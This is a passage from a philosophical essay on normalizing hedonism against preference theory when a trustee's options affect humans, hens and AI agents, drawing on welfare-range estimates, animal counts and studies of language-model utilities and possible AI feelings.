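A falling rate also reduces the weight of the agents' own preferences. At the original rate of 2, the gap between success and failure for a hundred agents would be worth 4,000 hedonic units. With ranges equalized over the larger set, it is worth 11.96, and however many agents are added it never exceeds 12, the gap between the historian's best and worst plans on hedonism. With variances equalized, it approaches 8.9 as more agents are added, if they share a goal. If their outcomes are separate, it keeps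 growing, but only as the square root of the number of agents, so each additional agent adds less than the one before.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors discuss a similar example. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, and total utilitarianism ranks them by total welfare. If the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will settle almost every practical question about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If they have equal stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will settle almost all of these questions. For the trustee, the stakes on preference theory grow with N while those on hedonism don't, so a rate calculated for one number of agents can be very unsuitable for another.

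This becomes a practical problem if she has to fix the rate before she knows the number. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Best utility normalisation method to date* raises the same difficulty about the size of the universe. Someone who normalizes while unsure of the size will devote almost all her efforts to total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than she expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

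Suppose the trustee is 99% confident that there will be one agent and gives a 1% chance to 10,000 agents with the same goal. The average variance of P is about 100 million, nearly all of it from the unlikely case, and r is 0.00045. If there is one agent, the difference between its success and failure is worth 0.009 hedonic units, and the historian's preferences hardly count either. If there are 10,000, the difference between their success and failure is worth 89 hedonic units, over seven times the largest difference that the historian's plans make according to hedonism. The theories have equal spread on average but not in either case, so preference theory has almost no influence if there is one agent and settles nearly every conflict if there are 10,000.

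### If AI agents might have feelings

All these results assume that the AI agents certainly feel nothing. Let q be the trustee's credence that they do have feelings, and suppose that, if so, success would bring an agent 10 units of pleasure and failure 10 units of pain. This is uncertainty about the agents, not about which theory of welfare is correct. Moral theories usually deal with such uncertainty by taking expected values, as Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors assume in their argument about voting power. The agent's two options are then worth 10q and −10q on hedonism, and with the historian's four plans in the same pool,

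r = √((80 + 200q²) / 220).

| q | r by variance | r by range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1 |

A small credence q makes little difference to the variance, because the variance depends on q squared. It makes no difference to the range until q exceeds 0.6, when the agent's expected pleasure exceeds the most that any of the historian's plans offers.

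Its effect is much larger when there are many agents. The agents' own rate is now 10q/10 = q instead of zero, so r no longer falls without limit. For N agents with separate outcomes,

r = √((20 + 100q²N) / (5 + 100N)).

| Number of agents | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00045 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

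The agents' possible feelings contribute as much to the variance of H as the historian's prospects do once N reaches 0.2/q², which is 20 agents if q is 0.1 and 2,000 if q is 0.01. As N grows further, r levels off close to q. This lower limit only slightly protects the weight of the historian's preferences, since at r = 0.01 plan A still beats plan B by 6.01 to 2.03.

The limit also has an implausible consequence for the agents. Suppose an agent strongly prefers to finish its task but would find the work unpleasant, if it could find anything unpleasant. Finishing is then worth −10q on hedonism and 10 on preference theory. At r = q the two cancel exactly, so a pain that the trustee thinks has a 1% chance of existing counts as much as a preference she is sure about. Equal say requires this when one kind of being dominates the options, because both theories must then have the same spread over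 that kind.

**Spread over outcomes.** The trustee could apply q differently, and MacAskill and colleagues have a reason to want this. In a case Tarsney put to them, an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that gives three options the values 20, 10 and 0. A second theory gives them the same values if a certain fact holds, and 0, 10 and 20 if it doesn't. She has a credence of 2/9 that the second theory is true and the fact holds, and 3/9 that the theory is true and the fact doesn't hold. On the second theory, the options' expected values are 8, 10 and 12. Equalizing the variances stretches these to the same spread as the first theory's values, so the third option wins by 5/9 to 4/9.

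Now she loses all her credence in the combination of the second theory and the fact. Her other credences rise in proportion, to 4/7 and 3/7. The first option then ranks highest because she gave up a view on which it was best. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively respond that moral theories should assign values only to outcomes, and that the agent should take an expectation over moral and factual possibilities together.

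If normalization equalizes the spread of values over outcomes, each of the agent's options splits into an outcome where the agent has feelings and one where it doesn't, and the first gets a share q of the option's weight. H is 10 or −10 with probability q, so its average square is 100q, whereas squaring its expected value gives 100q². The limit for r is therefore √q, which at q = 0.01 is 0.1, ten times the limit with expected values. The difference is greater with range normalization, because an outcome counts in full however improbable it is, so any positive credence that the agents have feelings raises the limit to 1.

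Expected values fit the argument from voting power better, because a choice between two options offers only an expected gain by hedonism's measure, and a one-in-a-billion chance that an agent feels pleasure barely changes that gain. But anyone who uses expected values has to accept verdicts that shift in the wrong direction in cases like Tarsney's.

Both calculations also hold the value of the historian's pleasure fixed, whether or not the agents have feelings. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, another LessWrong post, warns that expected values can differ radically depending on which unit one holds fixed across the possibilities. For example, fixing the value of human welfare tends to give other animals more priority than fixing the value of animal welfare does.

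The trustee may also doubt that an AI agent's goals amount to preferences. If her credence that they do is t, the agent's options are worth 10t and −10t on preference theory. With t = 0.1 and q = 0, the six options give r = 1.91 by variance and 2 by range, so adding one agent that probably lacks preferences barely changes the original rate. With enough agents, the doubt no longer keeps the rate near its original value, because even heavily discounted preferences add up. Using expected values, r then approaches q/t. This limit is 1 if she thinks AI agents are as likely to have feelings as preferences, however unlikely she thinks each is.

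## What is known about the size of the inputs

The numbers for the hens and the AI agent were invented. To replace them, the trustee would have to find out four things about each kind of being: how much her options change its pleasure, how much they change the satisfaction of its preferences, how many such beings they affect, and how far those beings gain and lose together. Research on animals mostly concerns pleasure and how many animals are affected, while research on AI systems mostly concerns preferences.

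### Animal pleasure

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* compares eleven farmed species with humans. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare that an individual can have at one time. For humans, "best" means the average welfare of an average person in full health.

Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pleasure directly. The researchers therefore started from theories of what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping an animal to learn or to compare options. They searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might indicate how well a species performs these functions, and used simulation to combine the results of several models. They adjusted for the possibility that some species experience more per second than others, and for the probability that each species is sentient, meaning that it feels anything. The table gives three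 of their results as fractions of the human range.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The intervals are lopsided. For chickens, the high estimate is 2.6 times the median, but the median is 166 times the low estimate.

Suppose the trustee's values of 20 and −20 for the hens correspond to the median estimate. The low estimate would make them 0.12 and −0.12, and the high estimate 52 and −52. If the hens' preferences stay the same, the variance rate for the historian and the hens together is 1.9 at the low estimate, 6.3 at the median and 15.9 at the high estimate. Plan B wins only above a rate of 2, so the trustee should choose it at the median and high estimates but not at the low one. Her choice changes when a chicken's range is about 0.033 of a human's,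 which is a tenth of the median estimate.

Rethink Priorities publish several objections alongside the estimates. They concede that the literature rarely shows that an animal lacks a trait, so the estimates are probably too high, though they don't know by how much. They scored each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. Parental care in chickens is obviously different from parental care in humans, but they saw no way to quantify the difference without building in a bias towards humans. The method ranks bees above salmon, which they find implausible. In the other direction, they treated missing data as evidence against sentience and for larger differences between species. They call the estimates placeholders, which seems right. A trustee could reasonably start from the medians, but not treat the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 as a finding.

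The estimates assume hedonism, so they can inform the H values but not the P values. Rethink Priorities say that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animal figures by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories of welfare too. Preference theory counts a pain only so far as the animal wants it to stop, so the reduced figure doesn't measure how much a chicken has at stake on that theory. If we used it anyway, a chicken would have 0.33 of the human range on hedonism and 0.11 on preference theory, which would make its own exchange rate three times the historian's, or 6 instead of the invented 20.

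A welfare range covers everything an animal could feel, whereas normalization uses the spread over the options that the trustee counts. Rethink Priorities illustrates how to get from one to the other. Its example assumes that a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as she could be, and that a hen in a cage-free system is a quarter as badly off as she could be. With the median estimate of the hen's range, 0.332 of a human's, and equal room for pleasure and pain, moving one hen out of a cage for a year is worth 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.083 years of healthy human life. If nine tenths of the hen's range lay below zero while the human range stayed symmetrical, the same move would be worth 0.15 years.

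### How many animals

Farmers slaughtered 85,444,639,663 land animals in 2023, about 1.8% more than in 2022, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). National livestock returns cannot be precise to eleven digits, but the order of magnitude is not in doubt.

Slaughter figures count the animals killed in a year, but a decision about living conditions depends more on how many are alive at once. A chicken that lives for six weeks adds one to the yearly slaughter but only about 0.12 to the average number alive. Our World in Data publishes a separate FAO series for poultry, up to 2024, which counts the birds present on a single date near the start of each year. Fish are harder to count because, as Faunalytics notes, the FAO records them by live weight, so estimates of their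 number depend on the average weight assumed for a fish.

The trustee needs the number of animals that her options affect, rather than either total. That is one flock for her fund, but it could be all of a country's hens for a regulator. Hens in one shed share cages, air and feed, so most decisions about them will make them better or worse off together.

### Utility functions in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, the systems that most current AI agents run on, give consistent answers about what they would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and gave 23 models pairs of these to choose between. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

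They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the gap between the means equals the square root in the denominator, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. If the gap is twice as large, it should choose x about 98% of the time.

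The larger models chose quite consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. As models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. This matters more for normalization than the rarity of cycles does, because it gives some reason to treat the differences between a model's utilities as meaningful, and not just their order. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

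### What one unit of utility means

In a fit of this kind, the noise in the model's choices sets the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every μ and every σ by ten leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so the data can't be used to choose between the two versions. Mazeika and colleagues report utilities from roughly −3 to 3, but a range of −30 to 30, with the σs scaled to match, would describe the same choices.

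Suppose the trustee's agent had fitted utilities of 3 for finishing the catalogue and −3 for losing it, and the trustee entered these as its P values. With the historian's four plans in the same pool, the variance rate would be √(80/38) = 1.45. If she used the same utilities multiplied by ten, the rate would be √(80/1,820) = 0.21, even though nothing about the agent had changed.

A researcher could try to remove the ambiguity by treating the noise in people's choices as the unit of utility, but this would measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea every time, while a person torn between two careers may change her mind daily even though a great deal is at stake. The fit would assign a larger gap to the tea drinker's options. The researcher could instead rescale every agent's utilities to the same variance, but this is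 variance normalization applied to beings instead of theories, and it makes all agents' preferences equally strong by stipulation.

Money doesn't provide a common unit either. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for particular features, but found that the order of the options still affected the choices of all the models tested. Even without that problem, dollar prices would put an AI preference and a human one on the same scale only if a dollar mattered equally to both.

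### Later tests

The most widely quotable result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives in each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. With an a of 0.3, a difference in b of only 0.69 on a scale from −3 to 3 produces a rate of ten to one.

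*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that in a similar comparison where GPT-4o could also give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally, regardless of nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They argue that a model without a preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, and that averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. Averaging accounts for complete indifference, but a slight, steady leaning would still look like a large difference in a forced choice. GPT-4o's answers when it had a neutral option make that explanation more plausible, at least for this result.

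Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes in five settings: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. To compare sizes, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, which gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the unit. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For one pair in ten, it was more than about 22 times the smallest.

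The same unevenness appears between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term outcomes. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points across eight ways of framing the situation, while others barely changed.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has a single set of preferences. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Cycles like this were too common to be random noise around one ranking, and a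 mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five, depending on the model.

This conflicts less with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* than it seems to. Chawla and colleagues used smaller models and compared items of one kind, where close calls are probably more common than between unlike items, such as a kayak and a fall in world poverty. But their result makes the P values hard to define. If one ranking gives an outcome a utility of 10, another gives it −10, and each governs half of the model's choices, the average utility is zero, even though every choice reflects a strong preference.

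Strong preferences should also affect behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that fitted utilities predict choices, with 94.4% accuracy on pairs left out of the fit. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know what had been promised preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

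The models could have done better, because a direct appeal to work hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. A model may care about an outcome without connecting it to the quality of an essay, but effort is one of the few signs of strength that doesn't come from the choices themselves, and here it was missing. I think this is the most serious evidence against giving AI agents large P values, at least when the preferences concern outcomes in the wider world. It bears less on an agent's preference for finishing its own task.

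### Whether AI systems feel anything

The trustee also needs H values for the agent. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026) examines an attempt by Ren and colleagues to measure the "experienced utility" of 56 models. They showed each model pairs of conversations, presented as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were fairly coherent, and across 42 models their correlation with separate happiness ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 0.47. Ren and colleagues also located a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones.

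Williams objects that such tests don't adequately distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgments or role-play. If correct, this objection rules out using the tests for normalization. The trustee needs separate lists for H and P. If both come from asking a model which of two things it favours, the ratio between their spreads doesn't show how its pleasure compares with its preferences. The zero point doesn't help, because it doesn't affect either spread.

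*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends the more positive view that AI systems already have states that play the causal role of welfare. It cites a "pain direction", a pattern of internal activity that other researchers found in 25 models. The pattern responds to harm aimed at the model, such as repeated rejection of its work. Neither side takes this to show that the states are conscious. Hedonism counts only felt pleasure and pain, so this evidence bears more on how large an agent's pleasures would be if it had any than on whether it has them.

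Surveys give some idea of how likely specialists think subjective experience in AI systems is. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems already had subjective experience, but the mean was 12.5% because a minority gave much higher answers. Their median was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. In early 2025, 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 20% that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, and 65% by 2100. According to the report, people who think such systems likely or important may be overrepresented.

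These are probabilities that some AI system has experiences. The trustee's q, her credence that her own agents feel pleasure and pain, should be no higher than her credence that some AI system does, and could be much lower. When agents with separate outcomes dominate her options, r levels off near q, so it would be about 0.01 if she adopted the median and 0.12 if she adopted the mean.

### How many agents, and how alike

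No official series comparable to the FAO's seems to exist for AI agents, and compiling one would first require deciding what counts as one agent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy handles 1,000 conversations. The trustee could count one agent, a thousand or a million. If each had a preference as strong as the archive agent's and their outcomes were independent, her rate would be 0.44, 0.014 or 0.00045. The right count depends on whether the model, each copy or each conversation can have preferences of its own, and a better census wouldn't settle that.

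Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable AI models have more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data. Copies of one model should be even more alike. The correlation of 0.96 between settings suggests that giving the copies different tasks would not change their broad priorities much.

But agents with similar preferences can still be rivals, like the two chess players. The trustee needs the correlation between the agents' outcomes across her options, which none of these studies measures.

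### Factors of two and orders of magnitude

Estimates of the yearly number of farmed land animals are probably accurate to well within a factor of two. The hedonic ranges of pigs and chickens are unlikely to exceed the median estimates by more than a factor of two or three, if the method behind those estimates is sound. Trade-offs within one language model typically vary by a factor of about two or three between settings, although some vary far more.

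The other inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. A chicken's hedonic range could be a hundredth of the median estimate or less, and the interval for a shrimp's hedonic range runs from zero to more than the human range. The credence that AI systems have feelings differs at least tenfold between reasonable summaries of a single survey. The number of agents can differ a millionfold depending on how "agent" is defined, and no one has measured the correlation between their outcomes.

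There isn't even a range of estimates for how strong an AI preference is relative to a human one, because the fitted utilities provide no unit for comparing them. If success and failure were worth 1 and −1 to the archive agent instead of 10 and −10, the variance rate for the historian and the agent together would be 1.9. If they were worth 100 and −100, it would be 0.06.

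## Whether a rate calibrated on humans alone survives

The trustee could keep most of this uncertainty out of her exchange rate by leaving the AI agent and the hens out of the calculation. Under this human-only calibration, she would set the rate using plans A to D, which affect only the historian, and then use the resulting rate of 2 in every decision the fund makes. Learning more about a hen's pain or the number of AI agents would still change what was at stake for them, but not how much a preference counts against a pleasure.

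### The case for starting with humans

Both theories apply to humans. The historian has pleasures, pains and preferences, so both theories have some spread over her options, and the rate is neither zero nor infinite. The agent's options alone would give a rate of zero, and options for an animal without preferences would give no rate. People can also say how they feel and what they want, and they often have to give up some of one for the other, as the historian does at her desk. We have no comparable evidence for hens, and the utilities that researchers have fitted to language models share no unit with human preferences.

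Calibrating on humans also suits Tarsney's method, which takes the rate from a pluralist theory. The method relies on judgments about how pleasure and satisfied preferences trade off when both matter, and most of the trustee's judgments of this kind are about human lives.

The method works only if the theories agree about why pleasure matters, and Tarsney describes how they might not. In his example, Clara accepts hedonism only if value is independent of anyone's attitudes, and accepts a pluralist theory only if value depends on what people happen to care about. She has no obvious reason to think that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both theories. The trustee should take this seriously, because these are natural reasons for finding hedonism and preference theory plausible.

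Even a rough human rate could be useful. Tarsney discusses a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's, with no explanation of why. The theory could value the interests of the badly off more than utilitarianism does, or value everyone else's less. He suggests it might still be plausible to value the interests of the badly off at between one and two times what utilitarianism assigns them. Similarly, a trustee who was sure only that the human rate lay between 1 and 4 could not choose between plans A and B, which tie at a rate of 2. But she could choose letting the agent finish its catalogue over plan A. Plan A scores 6 + r and the agent's success scores 10r, so the agent's success scores higher at every rate above ⅔, which includes her whole range.

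### Unequal say

Suppose the fund can afford either the historian's strong painkillers or the electricity that the agent needs to finish. At r = 2, the agent's success scores 20 and plan A scores 8, and no plan for the historian scores higher, so the trustee should buy the electricity. If she recalculates the rate from all six options, the rate falls to 0.60. The agent's success then scores 6.03 and plan A scores 6.60, so she should buy the painkillers.

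Someone who cares about equal say will object to keeping the rate at 2. Over the six options, the standard deviation of H is 3.65, and that of P, converted into hedonic units at this rate, is 12.11. Preference theory therefore has 3.3 times the spread of hedonism, and the ratio of their ranges is the same. With the hens added instead of the agent, hedonism has 3.2 times the spread of preference theory.

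Part of this imbalance is harmless. When a choice affects only the agent, hedonism ranks all the options equally, so preference theory determines the choice at any positive rate. If the trustee recalculates the rate, she gives the historian's preferences less weight to offset preference theory's influence over choices about the agent, where the two theories don't conflict. In this example, if every decision concerned only one kind of being, the theories would conflict only over the historian's care, and a rate of 2 would give them equal influence over it.

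The imbalance matters when beings of different kinds compete for the same money, and it grows with the number of agents. At r = 2, the trustee should pay for the agent's electricity unless her credence in hedonism is at least 75%. That threshold rises to 99.7% if the same money would let 100 agents finish, and to 99.997% for 10,000 agents.

### The anchor and the size of the world

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example of the same problem. Someone might match average and total utilitarianism in a one-person world, because average and total welfare are the same number there. In a world of billions, she would then nearly always have to follow total utilitarianism in decisions about population, even if she found average utilitarianism much more likely.

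MacAskill and colleagues quote a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden about a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness is now a, the total rises from 6 billion × a to 12 billion × a, while the average falls by a/2. If one unit of average happiness is worth one unit of total happiness, an agent should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

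She could instead match the theories in a world of 6 billion, so that making one person there happier counts equally on both. The fall in the average then counts as a loss of 3 billion × a, against a gain of 6 billion × a on total utilitarianism. She should support the policy only if her credence in average utilitarianism is below two thirds. The two calculations differ only in the world where she matches the theories.

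Human-only calibration is risky for the same reason. The trustee sets the rate by matching hedonism and preference theory on options without AI agents, then applies it to decisions that may involve thousands of them. The result is not extreme if there is only one agent, but with 10,000 agents her credence in hedonism hardly matters.

Sepielli once suggested that a pair of carefully described options could define a unit of moral value for all theories, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. MacAskill and colleagues object that theories disagree too much about any such pair. For example, the value of drinking an enjoyable cup of tea instead of continuing to write shrinks as the population grows on average utilitarianism, but not on total utilitarianism, where it doesn't depend on population size. Anyone using this pair to define the unit would therefore have to pick a population size,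 apparently at random.

The historian's plans are no better for this purpose. r would be 12/2 = 6 if the difference between A and D defined the unit, but 4/6 = 0.67 if the difference between B and C did.

MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied the case of average and total utilitarianism in depth, are inclined to accept the lopsided results. MacAskill and colleagues accept a similar result for two theories that agree about people alive today but disagree about whether to count people who might exist later. About 7 billion people were alive when their book appeared. If humanity has even a one in ten chance of surviving as long as a typical mammalian species, the expected number of future people is 10 to 20 trillion. The theory that counts them will therefore settle almost any decision affecting the long-term future, even for someone who thinks that theory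 is very unlikely to be true. MacAskill and colleagues don't regard this as evidence against the comparison.

The trustee got her rate of 2 from the spread of four plans, which is not evidence of how pleasure really compares with satisfied preferences. If the rate did describe that comparison, she could argue that unequal say reflects unequal stakes in the case of her 100 agents too.

### Which humans

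Human-only calibration also assumes that human options give one rate. Suppose the fund takes on a patient with cluster headaches, which cause extreme pain. Treating her is worth 30 on hedonism and 5 on preference theory, and leaving her untreated is worth −30 and −5. Every option still affects only humans. But the squares now sum to 1,880 for H and 70 for P, so

r = √(1,880/70) = 5.2.

Range normalization gives r = 60/10 = 6. When the trustee instead added the hens to the original plans, the rate rose only a little further, to 6.3 by variance and 6.7 by range.

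Adding options that affect only humans can have the same effect as adding the AI agent. Suppose a dying poet badly wants the fund to preserve his papers, and the trustee will decide after his death whether to keep or burn them. On the usual form of preference theory, the two options are worth 10 and −10 to him. On hedonism, both are worth zero, since he will feel nothing. These values are the same as the AI agent's, so the rate falls to 0.60.

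The table gives the scores of plan A and the agent's success at each human-only rate, using variance.

| Human options counted | r by variance | r by range | Score of plan A | Score of the agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans A to D | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| With the headache patient | 5.2 | 6 | 11.2 | 51.8 |
| With the poet's papers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| With both | 2.6 | 3 | 8.6 | 26.4 |

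The trustee should pay for the agent's electricity in every row except the one that adds only the poet's papers. Excluding AI agents therefore doesn't stop preferences without pleasure from affecting the rate, because humans have some too. An option's effect on the rate depends on its values for H and P, whatever species it concerns.

She could try to avoid this by using a much larger set of human options. If she had 1,000 options with the same average squares as the original plans (20 for H and 5 for P), adding the headache patient's two options would raise the variance rate only from 2 to 2.08, but the range rate could still jump to 6.

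Adding one option to a large set barely changes the variance rate, but the trustee still has to decide what kinds of option belong in the set. If a tenth of a medical charity's options were like the headache patient's and the rest were like the historian's, its rate would be 3.9. If a tenth of a literary foundation's options were like the poet's, its rate would be 1.1. Both rates are calibrated on humans alone, and both would be stable if the charities had thousands of options. A trustee who worked for both charities would have no reason to apply one rate rather than the other to AI agents.

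### Test scores and their reference group

Schools face a similar problem when they compare marks in different subjects. Suppose a year group's marks have a standard deviation of 10 in vocabulary and 5 in arithmetic. A pupil who scores 10 marks above the mean in both subjects is one standard deviation above it in vocabulary and two above it in arithmetic, so arithmetic looks like her stronger subject. In another year group with the same means but standard deviations of 10 and 20, the same marks would put her one standard deviation above the mean in vocabulary and only half of one in arithmetic, so vocabulary would look stronger.

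Both results are correct, because a standardized score describes where a pupil stands in a particular group. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same group. Even then, they show only which mark is more unusual, not how much vocabulary is worth as much as a given amount of arithmetic.

A rate calibrated on humans alone has the same limits. At r = 2, one preference unit counts as much as two hedonic units because the two amounts are equally large relative to the spread of the historian's plans. Those plans all lie within 1.34 standard deviations of their mean on both theories, but the agent's success is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean on preference theory, and curing the hens is 4.5 above it on hedonism.

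A teacher who saw scores that far from the mean would suspect that the reference group was wrong, as it would be for an adult taking tests meant for ten-year-olds. The adult's scores would show that she knew more than the children, but they would be a poor guide to which subject she was better at.

The trustee could still use human norms for AI agents as a convention, provided she uses the same norms throughout. A convention is enough for a school to report standardized scores, but the trustee also needs to know how much the agent's success is worth, which a convention can't establish.

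### Whether a real exchange rate would move

A defender of human-only calibration could reply that a real exchange rate wouldn't change when new beings came into existence, just as a kilogram doesn't get heavier when there are more objects to weigh. If adding an agent lowers the calculated rate from 2 to 0.60, the problem may be the use of range or variance to set the rate, not the decision to calibrate on humans.

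MacAskill and colleagues defend an account of value on which this reply makes sense. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. It seems possible for everything to be twice as heavy while all relative masses stay the same. Similarly, they argue, everything could matter twice as much on one theory as on another, even if all the ratios are the same on both. On this account, how two theories compare depends on the amounts of value they assign to options, not on which options are listed. So if a method gives a rate of 2 on Monday and 0.60 on Tuesday, at least one of those rates must be wrong.

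This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the arrival of AI agents changes the true rate. However, the same statistics change the rate from 2 to 5.2 when the headache patient arrives. If the change caused by the AI agents discredits the statistics, so does the change caused by the patient, and the trustee's original rate came from those statistics too. The reply therefore works only for a human rate that she reached in some other way, such as the rate of 1.5 from a pluralist theory.

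**Counting more kinds of being.** In the fifth chapter of their book, MacAskill and colleagues argue directly against "structural accounts", on which features such as range or variance determine how theories really compare. Their first example is a utilitarian who comes to extend moral status beyond humans to animals. Her old and new theories share the same hedonistic conception of welfare and agree completely about humans. MacAskill and colleagues don't apply the argument to AI systems, but doing so is easy.

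Suppose the trustee's version of preference theory counts only humans, and she then decides to count the AI agent too. The standard deviation of P over the six options rises from 1.83 to 6.06. If equalizing spread gave the true comparison between theories, plan B's lead over plan A on preference theory would shrink from 2 units to 0.60. She would have to conclude that the historian's wish to finish her book matters less than a third as much as she had thought, because the AI agent wants to finish a catalogue. It is far more natural to think that the historian's wish matters as much as before and that the agent's wish matters too.

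A defender of structural accounts could reject this intuition. MacAskill and colleagues respond that such intuitions are what made comparisons between theories seem possible. Someone who rejects them has less reason to think theories are comparable at all.

An earlier example, from MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), shows when the difference matters in practice. A doctor, Susan, has a limited supply of a drug for a human patient, Greg, and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. Curing Greg is worth 100 on both views. If she splits the drug, Greg recovers to 99 and each chimpanzee to 50.

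| Option | Chimpanzees don't count | Chimpanzees count equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Cure the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

MacAskill's table has a zero for curing Greg on the second view, which seems to be a slip, but splitting the drug wins either way. The two views already have the same range and variance, so normalizing them would change nothing.

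With ten chimpanzees and enough of the drug to cure or half-cure them all, the values on the second view would be 100 for curing Greg, 599 for splitting the drug and 1,000 for curing the chimpanzees. If Susan holds the value of curing Greg fixed across the two views, curing the chimpanzees has an expected value of 500, and splitting the drug 349. If she gives the views equal ranges or equal variances, splitting the drug again ranks highest. Curing the chimpanzees fits her beliefs better, since she thinks there is an even chance that each chimpanzee's recovery matters as much as Greg's.

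Like Susan, the trustee can hold human values fixed. If counting hens doesn't change the value of a unit of the historian's pleasure, and counting AI agents doesn't change the value of a unit of her satisfied preference, then the rate between them doesn't change either. This supports one half of human-only calibration, applying the human rate unchanged to other beings. It doesn't support the other half, calculating that rate from the spread of human options, which is itself a structural method. Both of Susan's views assign the same value to curing Greg, whereas hedonism and preference theory don't share a unit even for the historian.

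Even the supported half has exceptions, because the value assigned to human welfare can change too. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient. He later decides that the two are equally valuable. If he has stopped believing that rationality adds value, he should value human welfare less than before. If he has instead decided that animals are rational in the relevant sense, he should value animal welfare more and human welfare the same as before.

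The trustee could change her mind in either way. Perhaps she used to think that preferences mattered only in beings that feel. If she drops this requirement because she now thinks feeling never added to a preference's value, she may have to value the historian's preferences less. If their value fell by a factor of ten, as human welfare might for Thomas, r would fall from 2 to 0.2, and plan A would beat the agent's success by 6.2 to 2. She could hardly have settled the question from ordinary human cases, because people with preferences almost always have feelings too.

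A correct rate also would not determine how many preference units the agent's success is worth. At r = 2, that success scores 2 if it is worth one unit and 200 if it is worth a hundred, and it beats plan A only if it is worth more than four. Without a common unit for human and AI preferences, the trustee can't tell how many units it is worth, even if she knows exactly how human preferences compare with human pleasure.

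### A prior that already includes AI agents

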